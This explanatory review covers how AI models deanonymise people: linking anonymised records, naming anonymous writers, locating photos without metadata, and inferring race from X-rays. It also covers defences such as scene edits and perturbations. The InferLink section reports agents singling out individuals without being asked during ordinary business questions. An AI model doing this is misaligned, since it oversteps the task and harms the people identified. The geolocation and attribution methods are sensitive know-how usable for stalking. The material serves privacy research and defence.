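### Joining weak cues without being asked

Ko and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would also identify people without being asked. They first repeated the Netflix attack with agents that had plain instructions and could write their own code. Each agent received a few of a subscriber's ratings, with errors added, and had to find that subscriber among 1,000. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the classical method and 53% for Claude 4.5. This shows that an attacker no longer needs to design the algorithm, but the original dataset was 480 times as large, and the test doesn't show that the agents could have searched all of it.

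The researchers also revisited the search histories that AOL, an internet company, released without names in 2006. They removed histories in which users had searched for their own names, then picked 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. An AI agent with web access identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. This 25% success rate is not typical, because the chosen histories were unusually detailed. Identifying a user also links their name to every other search in the history, including those about illness, debt or divorce.

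The main experiment, InferLink, used invented data. Each test contained two tables of ten records, one of them anonymised, and exactly one person appeared in both. In one version, the user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 still singled out the shared person in 77% of these tests, and GPT-5 did so in 13%. When the user asked outright who appeared in both tables, the rates rose to 92% for Claude 4.5 and 85% for GPT-5.

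Each table has only ten records, so these tests measure an agent's tendency to link people more than its ability to do so. The researchers designed the questions to need both tables, which made some linking likely, but GPT-5 usually answered them without identifying anyone, so the linking was mostly unnecessary. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude 4.5's linking rate on the business questions from 77% to 7%, while its task-completion score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user asked about a named person, the same instruction lowered that score from 0.99 to 0.45.

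### Recognising a writer from a single text

All of these attacks look for facts about the writer. A simpler attack is to ask a model who wrote a text. The journalist Kelsey Piper described doing this in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument in April 2026. Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished draft about a television series into Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude named Piper as the author. It gave the same answer on a friend's computer and through the programming interface, so it was probably not reading account details.

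Claude also identified Piper as the author of a school progress report, a film review, a 15-year-old college application essay and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. Other models were less reliable. ChatGPT recognised her as the author of the review and the essay but attributed the television draft to Matthew Yglesias, while Gemini attributed it to Scott Alexander. Yglesias and Alexander are both prolific writers on similar subjects.

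Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its journalist Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence, because Claude may have seen the book in training. Other writers who tried the test had mixed results. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all identified one blogger from three short unpublished passages, but none identified the blogger from college application drafts written in 2003.

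Claude failed on Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) has since found the same pattern in a large controlled study. Models received one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2020. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, named the reviewer in 55% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 49%, Gemini 4 Argon in 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 22% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 5%.

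The models could not have memorised those reviews, but their training data probably included other work by the same people, so they may have inferred who wrote each review from what they had memorised about that person. In a separate question, the researchers asked each model to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0.

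On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of recent comments, but its success rate varied widely with how much the user had posted in the same forum over the past year. The rate was 69% for users with more than 500 posts there and 2% for those with none. It identified 26% of the 860 users at least once. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) discusses the study, though its title fits well-published academics better than it fits most people.

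The group at risk is growing, however. Less than two months before Fable 5.2 came out, Opus 5.5 had scored 17% on the same Reddit comments. More reasoning also raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 8% to 38% on accounts that were only slightly familiar to it, though there were only 19 such accounts.

Models can identify writers by content as well as style. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the public reviewers who cited their own work, compared with 17% of those who didn't. In another test, after a model rewrote texts to disguise their style while keeping the content, Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments fell from 16.8% to 10.4%, so the comments still held much of the identifying information. On a smaller set of private reviews, its accuracy fell much further, from about 41% to 15%.

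An attacker who can narrow down the candidates identifies people more accurately. ICML publishes a list of its reviewers, and giving Fable 5.2 that list raised its accuracy at identifying who wrote each of 2,000 reviews from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. Paper authors face the same risk. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) found that models could pick out a paper's author from a few candidates in the same field, which human reviewers could not reliably do.

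### Naming the wrong person

The people whom models wrongly name tend to resemble the real author. When Piper tested Claude on messages that a friend had written in a private chat group, it named two other members of the group, one of them Piper. It also attributed another friend's writing to someone else they both knew. Piper's explanation in The Argument is that friends pick up each other's writing habits. Such wrong guesses are hard to dismiss because the person named belongs to the same social circles as the author and may share the author's employer, city and opinions.

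Piper expects that companies will soon be able to paste a former employee's anonymous review into a model and learn who wrote it. If the model names the wrong former employee, that person could lose a reference or face a lawsuit, and would find it very hard to prove they didn't write it. Low cost also lets attackers target more accounts, which leads to more mistakes. At the web agent's error rate, an attacker who ran it on 100,000 accounts like those from Hacker News would get about 7,400 wrong names.

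A model's stated confidence helps to filter out wrong names. When Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time on the public texts that Desai and colleagues collected. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. But that precision depends on how many of the writers the model knows. In a workplace where few people have published anything, it would give fewer correct names to offset the wrong ones.

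Someone could also cause a false match on purpose. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to imitate 565 Reddit users, giving it only each username and the name of a forum, and then asked it who had written the imitations. For 74 of the 166 users it knew well and had already recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the user being imitated. Such imitations could mislead an accuser who relies on the model's answer, though the researchers didn't test whether they would fool a human reader.

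## Locating photographs without metadata

A phone normally records the time and place of a photo in the file's metadata, which most viewers never see. Deleting the metadata removes the coordinates, but general-purpose models can often work out the location from the scene itself. Location narrows the search for a person faster than most other facts, and it may be all a stalker wants to know.

### From climate to a street corner

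*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) splits the task of locating a photo into steps to study how models do it. In the paper's attack, GeoTrace, a model must first list the clues in a photo, such as plants, climate, building style, road markings and signs, and rate its confidence in each, without guessing the location. It then chooses the most likely country, followed by the state or province, city, neighbourhood and street. At each level it can search the web to check its choice against the clues, and it is instructed to stop at a coarser answer if the evidence runs out.

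One of the photos was taken from above a shopping street with red kerbs. The architecture, road markings and shops suggested a prosperous American suburb. The model read signs for Sephora and Blue Nile, and a faint, distant one for Pinstripes. Each chain has many branches, but the model found all three in one development in Austin, Texas. It also proposed an apartment building as the photographer's location.

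The last steps in locating a photo are the hardest. Placing it within 25 km takes about 16 bits of information, based on the Earth's land area. Narrowing that to 1 km takes another nine, because a circle with a 25 km radius has 625 times the area of one with a 1 km radius. Climate and vegetation usually vary little over 25 km, so they can provide few of those nine bits.

Gemini 3 Flash's explanations fit this pattern. They cited signs for 69% of the photos it placed within 1 km and small street fixtures for 66%. For photos it placed only roughly, they mostly cited the type of environment (80%), plants (75%) and climate (75%). These figures are only suggestive, since a model may not have reached its answer the way its explanation describes.

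### Results on 525 ordinary photos

Shi and colleagues gathered 525 outdoor photos from four existing datasets and eight members of their research group. The photos came from six world regions and showed natural, urban and residential scenes as well as people. The researchers removed the metadata, used a program to discard photos that resembled landmarks, and then checked the rest by eye for famous or easily identified places.

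| Guess within | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 25.71% | 16.95% |
| 25 km | 58.48% | 48.38% |
| 200 km | 78.86% | 66.86% |
| 2,500 km | 94.86% | 87.05% |

The whole run cost $95 with Gemini 3 Flash and $64 with GPT-5-mini, or between 12 and 18 cents a photo.

Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 9 km but a mean error of 521 km, because a few of its guesses were thousands of kilometres out. Zhang and Cheng (2025) saw a similar gap in other models in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, and suggested that it arises because guesses tend to be either very good or very bad. For example, a model shown a building in the Spanish colonial style might guess Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, but is unlikely to guess a random spot 200 km from Mexico City.

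The step-by-step method accounts for much of the street-level accuracy. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5-mini for the location, it placed 7.6% of photos within 1 km. Web search raised this to 11.1%, and GeoTrace raised it to 17.0%.

The screening removed landmarks but not all readable text. One photo shows a tall ship in San Diego beside the words "tall ship of California". The 25.71% figure therefore includes some photos that contain place names, and it would probably be lower without them.

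### Stronger models and better players

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models do much better than small, cheap ones like Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 2,524 street photos from places where people had checked in on Foursquare, a location-sharing app. Gemini 3 Flash placed 14.9% within 500 metres, compared with 11.1% for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5.3% for GPT-5.5. On photos from the sharing site Flickr, however, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3 Flash by 19.2% to 15.4%.

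Some larger models, but not all, clearly outperformed the others in a test based on GeoGuessr, an online game in which players work out where they are from Google Street View. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 23 models turn, zoom and move through the scenes from 42 rounds of the game's world finals. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, averaging 4,352 points out of 5,000, equivalent to an error of 207 km. GPT-5.5 averaged 3,815, Gemini 3 Flash 2,851 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 594. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of 70 km. The finalists had only a minute per round, but they could place their guess on a map, which the models could not.

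Models often score low on this test because they fail to answer. Nearly half of their attempts at the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model gave up or ran out of steps. On a separate set of 80 locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on those it answered. An attacker who can get such a model to guess would learn much more than its overall score suggests.

Whether models outperform people depends on how skilled the people are. In *GeoAgent* (2026), another test that involved moving through street scenes, Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 5 km, against 996 km for the human comparison. Ordinary players are the more relevant comparison for most privacy risks, because few people are likely to have their photos studied by a world-championship finalist.

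### Why the headline figures differ so much

Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, ran 25 models on four sets of images. GPT-4.1 did best overall, but its results varied enormously between sets. The table shows three of them alongside a result from Zhang and Cheng:

| Images | Model | Share located |
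|---|---|---|
| Photos like those on social media | GPT-4.1 | 61% within 1 km |
| Street panoramas from large cities | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% within 1 km |
| Flickr photos | GPT-4.1 | 19.1% within 1 km |
| Street views from around the world | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% within 100 km |

The last row is even worse than it looks, because a circle with a 100 km radius has 10,000 times the area of one with a 1 km radius.

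About 85% of the photos in the social-media set contain text, such as a shop sign, which a model can read and match to what it has memorised. The worldwide street views came from 225 countries and territories and included rural areas, where an image may show little except a road and some trees. Zhang and Cheng also used street views, but only from within 10 km of the centres of the world's most populous cities, and they joined views in four directions into one panorama. Their models therefore had more buildings and signs to work with.

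The 61% may also be imprecise. Every model's score on that set is a whole-number percentage, which is consistent with a sample of 100 photos. If the sample was that small, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

These figures don't measure the risk to a particular person, who may have posted hundreds of photos. If each photo had an independent 25.71% chance of revealing its location to within 1 km, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of ten photos would do so. In practice, the chances are not independent for one person's photos, and the attacker would still have to tell which guess was right. But several guesses in the same neighbourhood would strongly suggest that those guesses were right.

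### Photos taken at home

Most of these datasets show streets and places that people visited, but a stalker is more likely to want a home address. For the DoxBench dataset in *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore took 500 iPhone photos, many of them in or around homes, in six areas of California. They staged more than 100 scenes, including selfies, and kept details such as house numbers and number plates in view. The photos were new, so the models could hardly have memorised them.

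The researchers counted a guess as precise if it was within 564 metres, the threshold for "precise geolocation" in California's privacy law. They tested OpenAI's o3, the model behind the April 2025 craze for asking ChatGPT to locate photos. Its first guess was precise for 14.7% of photos, and at least one of its three guesses was precise for 20.1%. GPT-5's first guess was precise for 17.4% of photos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's for 19.7%. A group of 268 crowdworkers, who could search the web but had little experience with the task, reached 6.0%.

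The median error was 5.5 km for o3 and 37 km for the crowdworkers. The o3 median covers only the 81% of photos for which it gave a usable address, so the comparison makes o3 look more accurate than it was.

Photos taken at home were harder to locate than portraits taken elsewhere. Across the models, the share of precise first guesses was 11 percentage points lower for photos of homes without people, and another three points lower for photos of people at home. Luo and colleagues also recreated a 2019 case in which a stalker used reflections in a Japanese singer's eyes to find her home. Photos whose only clues were reflections were the hardest to locate; 3.5% of first guesses were precise.

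### What search tools add

OpenAI's o3 can already zoom in on an image and search the web. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built around o3 with further tools, including reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures online. A text search relies on a description of the scene, which loses much of the visual detail.

On 1,000 Flickr photos, the agent's gains over o3 alone were modest and uneven. Among the 349 photos that the agent rated "difficult", it named the right country for 40.1%, compared with 35.5% for o3, and the right city for 11.7%, compared with 9.7%. The city-level difference is about seven photos. The agent answered "unknown" half as often as o3 on these photos, but many of its extra guesses were wrong. On moderately hard photos it did slightly worse than o3, and reverse image search on its own did even worse at country level, probably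 because lookalike places misled the model.

Tools helped more in some other tests. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash text recognition, web search and maps to check its first guesses. On photos from Chinese cities, this raised the share placed within 25 km of the true location from 45% to 63%. On Flickr photos, many of them taken indoors, the share rose only from 51% to 52%. A map can confirm that a market stands beside a certain road, but it is of little use for a photo of a living room. The agent in *LocationAgent* (2026) placed over half of the photos in its own benchmark within 1 km, while leading models without its tools placed only about 40% within 25 km.

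### Why hiding the obvious clues is not enough

Zhang and colleagues changed the location metadata in a set of photos, and o3 still named the right city for 27% of them, the same share as before, because it was working from the picture.

Blurring or painting over a sign removes information, but other clues may point to the same place. Luo and colleagues covered the most revealing detail in a photo of Cleveland, Ohio, and o3 still found the location from the waterfront and railway tracks. When they did the same to a photo of Suzhou, China, o3 could name only the city. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recognised a shopping area in Columbus, Ohio, partly from a Tiffany & Co. shopfront. Removing the shopfront did not change the model's answer.

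Shi and colleagues had a model find the revealing details in all 525 of their photos and replace them with plausible scenery. GPT-5-mini's share of guesses within 1 km fell from 17.0% to 10.9%, but its share within 25 km fell only from 48.4% to 44.0%. The removed details had helped GPT-5-mini find the street, as the models' explanations suggested, but when it could find the city, the rest of the scene was usually enough.

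Random visual noise is even less reliable. In one of Luo and colleagues' photos, moderate noise made o3 misread the street names "Edgewood" and "Norwood" as "Englewood" and "Dogwood", which made its guess worse. With more noise, it could no longer read the signs, so it relied on other clues and its guess partly recovered.

A visible notice can work well if the model follows it. When Zhang and colleagues added the words "Geolocation of this image is prohibited" to photos, the share for which o3 gave no location rose from 33% to 94%. But the notice leaves the location clues in the photo, and an attacker can crop it out or use a model that doesn't follow it.

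### Making the scene point elsewhere

If the remaining clues still identify the right city after one is removed, adding a false clue might outweigh them. Xu and colleagues edited the Columbus photo to include a plaque with the name of José Martí, the Cuban writer, and the model changed its guess to Coral Gables, Florida.

Shi and colleagues' defence, GeoShift, does this systematically. A model first identifies features to keep, such as climate, terrain and building density, and selects a distant place that shares them. It then selects a few small details and generates changes that would fit the false location. An image generator edits only those areas, and the program can add a faint watermark naming the false place. In the San Diego photo, GeoShift changed the ship's name from "Surprise" to "Endeavour", replaced "California" with "Australia" and the American flag with an Australian one,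 and changed another sign to read "Sydney".

When Gemini 3 Flash planned the edits, about three per photo, the share of photos that the same model could locate to within 1 km as an attacker fell from 25.71% to 3.81%, and the share within 25 km fell from 58.48% to 12.00%. Its median error rose from 9 km to 1,156 km. The edits also reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy within 1 km, from 16.95% to 2.48%. The protection remained after ordinary image compression and resizing.

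The false clues have to agree with one another and with the scene. When a weaker open model, Qwen3-VL, planned the edits, Gemini 3 Flash still placed 9.3% of photos within 1 km.

Shi and colleagues then tested attackers who knew about the defence. Asking Gemini 3 Flash to focus on the overall look of the scene rather than small details raised the share of photos it located within 1 km from 3.8% to 5.7%. Allowing it three guesses raised that share to 9.0%, and the share within 25 km from 12.0% to 23.6%. Counting a photo as located if any of the three guesses is close enough is a generous measure, though a stalker could well check three places. The researchers did not report a test with reverse image search, which might find another photo of the same scene with its original signs.

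The defence's failures suggest that better models could defeat it more often. In 65% of them, the attacking model detected contradictions among the clues and rejected the false ones. In the other 35%, the photograph contained a distinctive feature that small edits couldn't replace.

### Changes too small to see

Another approach leaves the signs alone and alters pixels throughout the image by amounts that people are meant not to notice. These changes, called adversarial perturbations, are calculated to mislead a model. To calculate them, the defender needs to know how each small change would affect the model's output, and companies don't reveal this information for their commercial systems. Defenders therefore usually calculate the changes on an open model and hope that they also mislead the closed ones.

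*GeoShield* (2025) applies this method to location, and in its own experiments it prevented accurate guesses while keeping images usable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that GeoShield worked on street views but protected everyday photos less well, and that it was less effective against newer models with stronger reasoning. They had an interest in finding faults because they were proposing a rival method, which perturbs an image generator's internal representation of the photo instead of directly changing its pixels. With this method, none of five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, located more than 5% of photos to within 1 km.

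Shi and colleagues argue that edits to the scene should stay effective longer than perturbations, which depend on quirks of particular models. This is plausible, but they compared their editing method, GeoShift, only with other kinds of editing. Xu and colleagues compared their own editing method, GeoCloak, with a perturbation method called M-Attack-U. On DoxBench photos, GeoCloak reduced GPT-5's accuracy at naming the city from 32.2% to 9.5%, and M-Attack-U reduced it to 8.8%. GeoCloak's main advantage was that its images scored closer to the originals on automatic measures of quality.

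A more basic advantage of edits over perturbations is that they can also hide details from human investigators. Someone who zooms in on a perturbed photo can still read the street sign, but replacing the sign removes the original wording from the file.

### The cost of publishing an altered photo

GeoShift's edits make a photo untrue. This may not matter much for a holiday snapshot, but a changed sign in a property advertisement could mislead a buyer, and a changed sign could also discredit a photo that someone later needs as evidence. The false location is also a real place, so an attacker might go looking for the person there.

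Shi and colleagues measured the subtlety of the edits with two automatic scores of similarity to the original photo. Neither score measures whether a friend would notice the wrong flag on a ship. Editing cost 3 to 6 cents and took 36 to 55 seconds per photo. The researchers used Google's image editor to make the changes even when Qwen3-VL planned them locally, so an owner who did the same would have to send the photo to a company.

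Protecting a whole account is harder than protecting one photo. If GeoShift gave one picture of a house a false location in Sydney and another a false location in Cape Town, the contradiction would reveal the edits. Shi and colleagues suggest assigning the same false location to every photo of a place. That would not help with unedited photos the owner has already posted, or with photos that friends or neighbours have taken of the same street.

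The tests also covered only models available at the time, and anyone can save a photo and try again with a better model years later. GeoShift permanently removes the details it replaces, but it deliberately keeps the terrain, vegetation and general layout, which a future model may be able to use better. Cropping a portrait until no background remains removes more of the picture, but it leaves no scenery for even a much stronger model to use.

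## Reading a patient's race from an X-ray

AI models can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but nobody has found which part of the image reveals it. People therefore don't know what to hide in an X-ray, whereas they can see and cover a street sign in a photo.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image classifiers to identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists widely assumed was almost impossible. They treated race as a social rather than biological category and used the race that patients had reported. Their three main collections together held chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. They limited the task to Asian, Black and White patients because other groups were too small or the hospitals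 had recorded them inconsistently.

The classifiers' AUC (the chance of scoring a random member of a group above a random non-member) was 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from a different hospital. Classifiers that distinguished only Black from White patients reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, 0.91 on neck X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms. The researchers did not test radiologists on the task, so the comparison with human experts relies on radiologists' own beliefs about whether they can do it.

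As with the Facebook predictions, precision depends on how common the group is. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a model with an AUC of 0.98 can use a cut-off that classifies 93% of each group correctly. At a hospital like Emory, where about half the patients are Black, 93% of the patients it labelled Black would be Black. In CheXpert, where about 7% of patients with a recorded race are Black, only about 48% would be.

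### Looking for the cue

If the classifiers recognised race only through something like body weight, then weight alone should predict race almost as well as the image does. Gichoya and colleagues tested several such explanations:

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
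| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None came close to the images, which gave 0.81 for mammograms and over 0.95 for chest X-rays.

The classifiers identified race about as well in patients whose X-rays showed nothing wrong, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95. This suggests they didn't depend on signs of disease, a plausible cue because some heart conditions are more common among Black Americans. However, when the researchers trained a model on patients with the same distribution of diseases in each racial group, its AUC for Black patients was only 0.75. The drop may be due to the smaller training set or to the loss of disease as a cue.

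Bone density was another possible explanation, because Black patients have denser bones on average and dense bone looks brighter on an X-ray. The researchers capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% and retrained the classifiers. The AUC for Black patients stayed at 0.94 to 0.96, though they could not check whether some information about bone remained.

The researchers also degraded the images. One filter removed the broad shapes and kept only edges and fine texture. Race remained easy to predict even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Shrinking the images to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even 4 × 4 pixels gave better-than-chance results. Noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. However, the researchers added the noise and blur only to the test images, so a classifier trained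 on similarly degraded images might have done better.

Gichoya and colleagues also divided each X-ray into nine squares. They describe a single square as almost as good as the whole image in most cases, but the figures in the study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), are more mixed. The AUC for distinguishing White patients from others was 0.90 or 0.91 with any one square blacked out. With only one square left, it was 0.87 or 0.88 for squares in the top row, about 0.81 in the middle row and 0.60 to 0.75 in the bottom row.

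These results suggest that the information is spread across the image and that much of it is redundant. A rough calculation shows why this makes it hard to remove. Suppose an X-ray contained 267 independent cues, each as weak as body mass index, with an AUC of 0.55. Together they would give an AUC of 0.98, and deleting ten of them would lower it only to 0.978. Real cues overlap, so the actual number could be very different, but a hospital would still have to remove nearly all of them. Banerjee and colleagues could substantially reduce the classifiers' performance only by severely degrading the images, often too much for a radiologist to use them for diagnosis.

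### The dispute over the cause

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) argues that models may infer race from confounders rather than detect race itself. Confounders here are other features that happen to be more common in one group.

The researchers trained models on echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart) from Stanford and tested them on patients at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The models predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85 and age to within about nine years on average, but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71. Models trained on Cedars-Sinai echocardiograms showing the same view of the heart did even worse on race, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.60.

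Duffy and colleagues tested the effect of confounders by building sets of patients in which race increasingly overlapped with sex or age. In one set, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. The AUC for race rose with the overlap from 0.53 to 0.85, by which point a model could predict race as well as it could recognise sex or age. Patients' other diagnoses alone predicted whether they were White with an AUC of 0.62. Chronic kidney disease, for instance, appeared in 41% of Black patients' records and 25% of White patients' records.

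This shows that confounders can make a model appear to recognise race, but not that they did so in the X-ray study, where predictions of race from age, sex, disease and body build together scored only 0.65. A chest X-ray also shows much more of the body than a heart ultrasound does, and Duffy and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to other kinds of scan.

Some confounders may come from how staff take the image. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traces part of the effect to technical settings, including the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body, which often depends on whether the patient is well enough to stand. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues ignored anatomy and predicted race using only a count of how many pixels had each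 shade of grey.

*RadDiff* (2026) concludes that non-biological confounders account for most of a model's ability to predict race. It bases this on a comparison of X-rays from White and Asian patients that a classifier had found especially easy to tell apart, but the classifier may not have used the differences found between those two sets. Gichoya and colleagues also found that race remained predictable when all the images came from one type of machine or one hospital site, so differences in equipment can't be the whole explanation.

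How a classifier detects race matters for medicine, because a model that relies on hospital routines may fail when those routines change. It matters less for privacy, because an attacker can exploit a confounder as easily as anatomy. The X-ray classifiers still worked at other hospitals, but those were all in the United States and may share the same patterns of illness and care.

### Encoding race and using it

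A model can recognise a patient's race without using it to make a diagnosis. Most image classifiers first turn a scan into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a final layer weighs those numbers to produce a diagnosis. The representation encodes race if someone can predict race from it, but the model uses race only if that information affects the diagnosis.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to detect disease also encodes race. They froze the network and trained a new final layer to predict race, which it did with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. They concluded that such models probably incorporate cues about race into their decisions.

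Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that this test cannot support that conclusion. The test gave an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80 for a disease network, but also 0.77 to 0.79 for a network trained only on everyday photographs and 0.67 to 0.75 for one with random, untrained settings. They explain this with the example of sorting objects by colour and shape. If colour depends on the sum of two numbers and shape on their difference, the shape can be worked out from the two numbers, but a model that uses only the sum does not use shape.

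The worry that diagnostic models might use race grew out of *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which examined how often models wrongly label patients from under-served groups as healthy. Glocker and colleagues set a cut-off at which their models made this mistake for 20% of ill patients overall. For Black patients, the rate was 23% in the CheXpert dataset and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. After they rebalanced the test patients by race, age and disease, the rates fell to 20% and 21%. In the rebalanced CheXpert test, however, the model detected fluid around the lungs in only 72% of Black patients who had it, compared with 78% of White patients.

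Unequal error rates can arise even if a model ignores race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which covers 117 chest X-ray models, attributes such differences to using a single cut-off for everyone. But Everyday AI describes a 2024 study by some of Gichoya's co-authors in which the models that best predicted demographics also had the largest "fairness gaps". That correlation is consistent with models using race but doesn't prove that they do.

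### Erasing an attribute from a model

A more direct test of use is to erase race from the representation and see whether diagnosis gets worse. The simplest method treats each representation *x* as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. It finds the direction *d*, of length 1, that leads from one group's average to the other's, and removes that component from every patient:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *d*)*d*

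Both groups then have the same average. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a closely related method to six models and 230,697 X-rays in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. The models encoded race with an average AUC of 0.83, but erasing it lowered their AUC for detecting ten chest findings by only 0.0015. They encoded heart failure less clearly, with an AUC of 0.77, but erasing it lowered detection AUC by 0.018, twelve times as much. Erasing race also barely changed the gap in accuracy between racial groups, which fell from 0.071 to 0.070.

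Other attributes do seem to affect diagnoses. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) erased information about age and sex from models trained to detect glaucoma in retinal photographs, and the AUC fell by up to 0.09 in one dataset. That could mean the models treated old age as evidence of glaucoma, or that ageing and glaucoma change the eye in similar ways. Sharma therefore paired each patient with a healthy person of about the same age. The loss disappeared, which suggests that the models had been using age as a shortcut. There were only 79 pairs, and Sharma did not test race.

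This kind of erasure is also incomplete. Suppose one number in the representation is always 0 for one group, and is −1 or 1 equally often for the other. Both groups average 0, so a model that only adds up weighted numbers can't use it to tell them apart. But the number's square is always 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. After Kim and colleagues erased race, a small neural network could still predict it with an AUC of 0.91.

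A hospital could instead alter the X-rays before training. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cropped the images to a box around the lungs and trained a disease model on them. On another hospital's patients, the AUC for reading race from the model's representation fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while its diagnostic AUC barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. On patients from the original hospital, cropping did not reduce the encoding of race. The race AUCs are much lower than Gichoya's because they measure what a disease model retains, not what a classifier trained to recognise race can find in the image. Cropping therefore offers little protection to someone whose X-ray has been shared.

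### Detecting who was in the training data

A model can also reveal that a patient's scan was in its training data. An attack that tries to discover this is called membership inference. MCML's *Study Reveals Privacy Risks in Medical AI* (2026) warns that inclusion alone can harm someone. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, for example, inclusion would reveal the diagnosis.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, tested whether a model that encodes more about patients also exposes them more, using 15,000 patients from each of two public X-ray collections. They fed representations from existing networks into sets of 200 small classifiers and trained each classifier on a random half of the patients set aside for the test. Each of those patients was therefore in the training data for 100 of the classifiers in a set but not for the other 100. Classifiers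 tend to give more confident, correct answers about scans they have trained on, and the attack uses that difference to infer whether a patient was in the training data.

The AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, depending on the network and classifier. But how strongly a representation encoded a patient's sex, race or age did not predict how exposed that patient was. In all 72 tests on CheXpert, the correlation was practically zero (between −0.035 and 0.035). In the other collection, the only exceptions were for age, where stronger encoding went with slightly less exposure.

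Erasing sex, race and age did not make patients harder to detect either. For the most exposed set of classifiers, the attack's AUC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. With one network, however, erasure made diagnosis fairer by cutting the excess rate at which classifiers wrongly declared patients under 40 healthy from 17 percentage points to 5.

Shorter training did reduce exposure. In one case, cutting it from 30 passes through the data to 5 lowered the attack's AUC from 0.907 to 0.694 with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. Patients with unusual findings were also more exposed, which may explain an apparent conflict with another study. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) found that membership attacks succeed more often against under-represented groups, including racial minorities. Patients from a small group may be unusual in the training data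 even if their scans reveal race no more clearly than anyone else's.

But Askari and Golnari's erasure was incomplete. A small neural network could still recover sex almost perfectly from one set of representations, with an AUC of 0.994, so the experiment doesn't show what complete removal would do. They also tested only small classifiers on top of frozen networks, and training a whole network on patients' scans might give different results.

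### When the inference becomes a privacy harm

The hospitals in these studies had already recorded most patients' race, so the researchers could check the predictions. A hospital therefore learns little when a model infers race from a scan. The main danger there is unequal treatment, which would be hard to notice because radiologists can't tell a patient's race from the same scan. The inference becomes a privacy harm when a scan reaches someone who doesn't have the patient's record.

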